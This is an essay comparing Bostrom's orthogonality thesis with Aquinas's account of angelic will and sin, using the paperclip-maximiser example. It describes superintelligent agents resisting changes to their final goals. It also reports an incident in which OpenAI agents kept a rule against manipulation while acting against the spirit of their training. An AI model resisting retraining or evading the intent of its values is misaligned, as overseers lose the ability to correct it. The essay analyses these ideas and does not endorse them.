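In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence, he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might therefore want only to calculate the digits of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to understand a complicated goal.

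The thesis is plausible because knowing how to do things does not settle what to do. A doctor and a poisoner can use the same chemistry, and learning more of it will not turn one into the other. Some philosophers reply that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it. Bostrom answers that a mind might be superb at planning and still lack that understanding, or not be moved by it.

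Aquinas agreed that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, since he thought the first angel to rebel was probably the most intelligent. But he would have rejected the orthogonality thesis, because he held that every being with an intellect, including the devil, naturally wants happiness and wants other things only for some good it sees in them.

Aquinas could describe a paperclip-making machine as a mind that looks for happiness in paperclips, as a miser looks for it in money. He would have to add that it was mistaken, and he did not think angels made mistakes of that kind. Bostrom would say that the machine only needs to choose whatever leads to more paperclips, and need not look for happiness or regard paperclips as good. If "seeing something as good" just means aiming at it, Aquinas's principle that a will seeks what it sees as good is true of this machine but doesn't help us predict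 what it will do. If it means recognising that a thing is worth having, the principle rules out such a machine only if everything that pursues goals must have a will in Aquinas's sense.

A better medieval parallel is the hypothetical angel of Anselm and Scotus, which desires only its own advantage and cannot restrain itself. A machine that pursued paperclips without limit would be similar, though its goal need not be its own advantage.

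Angels and machines also go bad for different reasons. For Aquinas, an angel that sins goes against its natural inclination. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect a machine to be inclined towards good goals, though it does not imply that bad ones are likely. A machine's inclinations depend on its training, and Pachocki thinks the main danger is that a model will not carry the values it learned in training over to new situations. He describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned. The devil's sin was not a failure of this kind, because he understood well enough what he owed to God.

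Bostrom also expected many superintelligent agents to resist changes to their final goals. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if someone changed its goal. This resembles one explanation of why demons never repent, which is that they judge everything by the goal they have already chosen. But Aquinas held that only God can change an angel's will from within, whereas engineers can retrain a model, at least while they control the computers it runs on.
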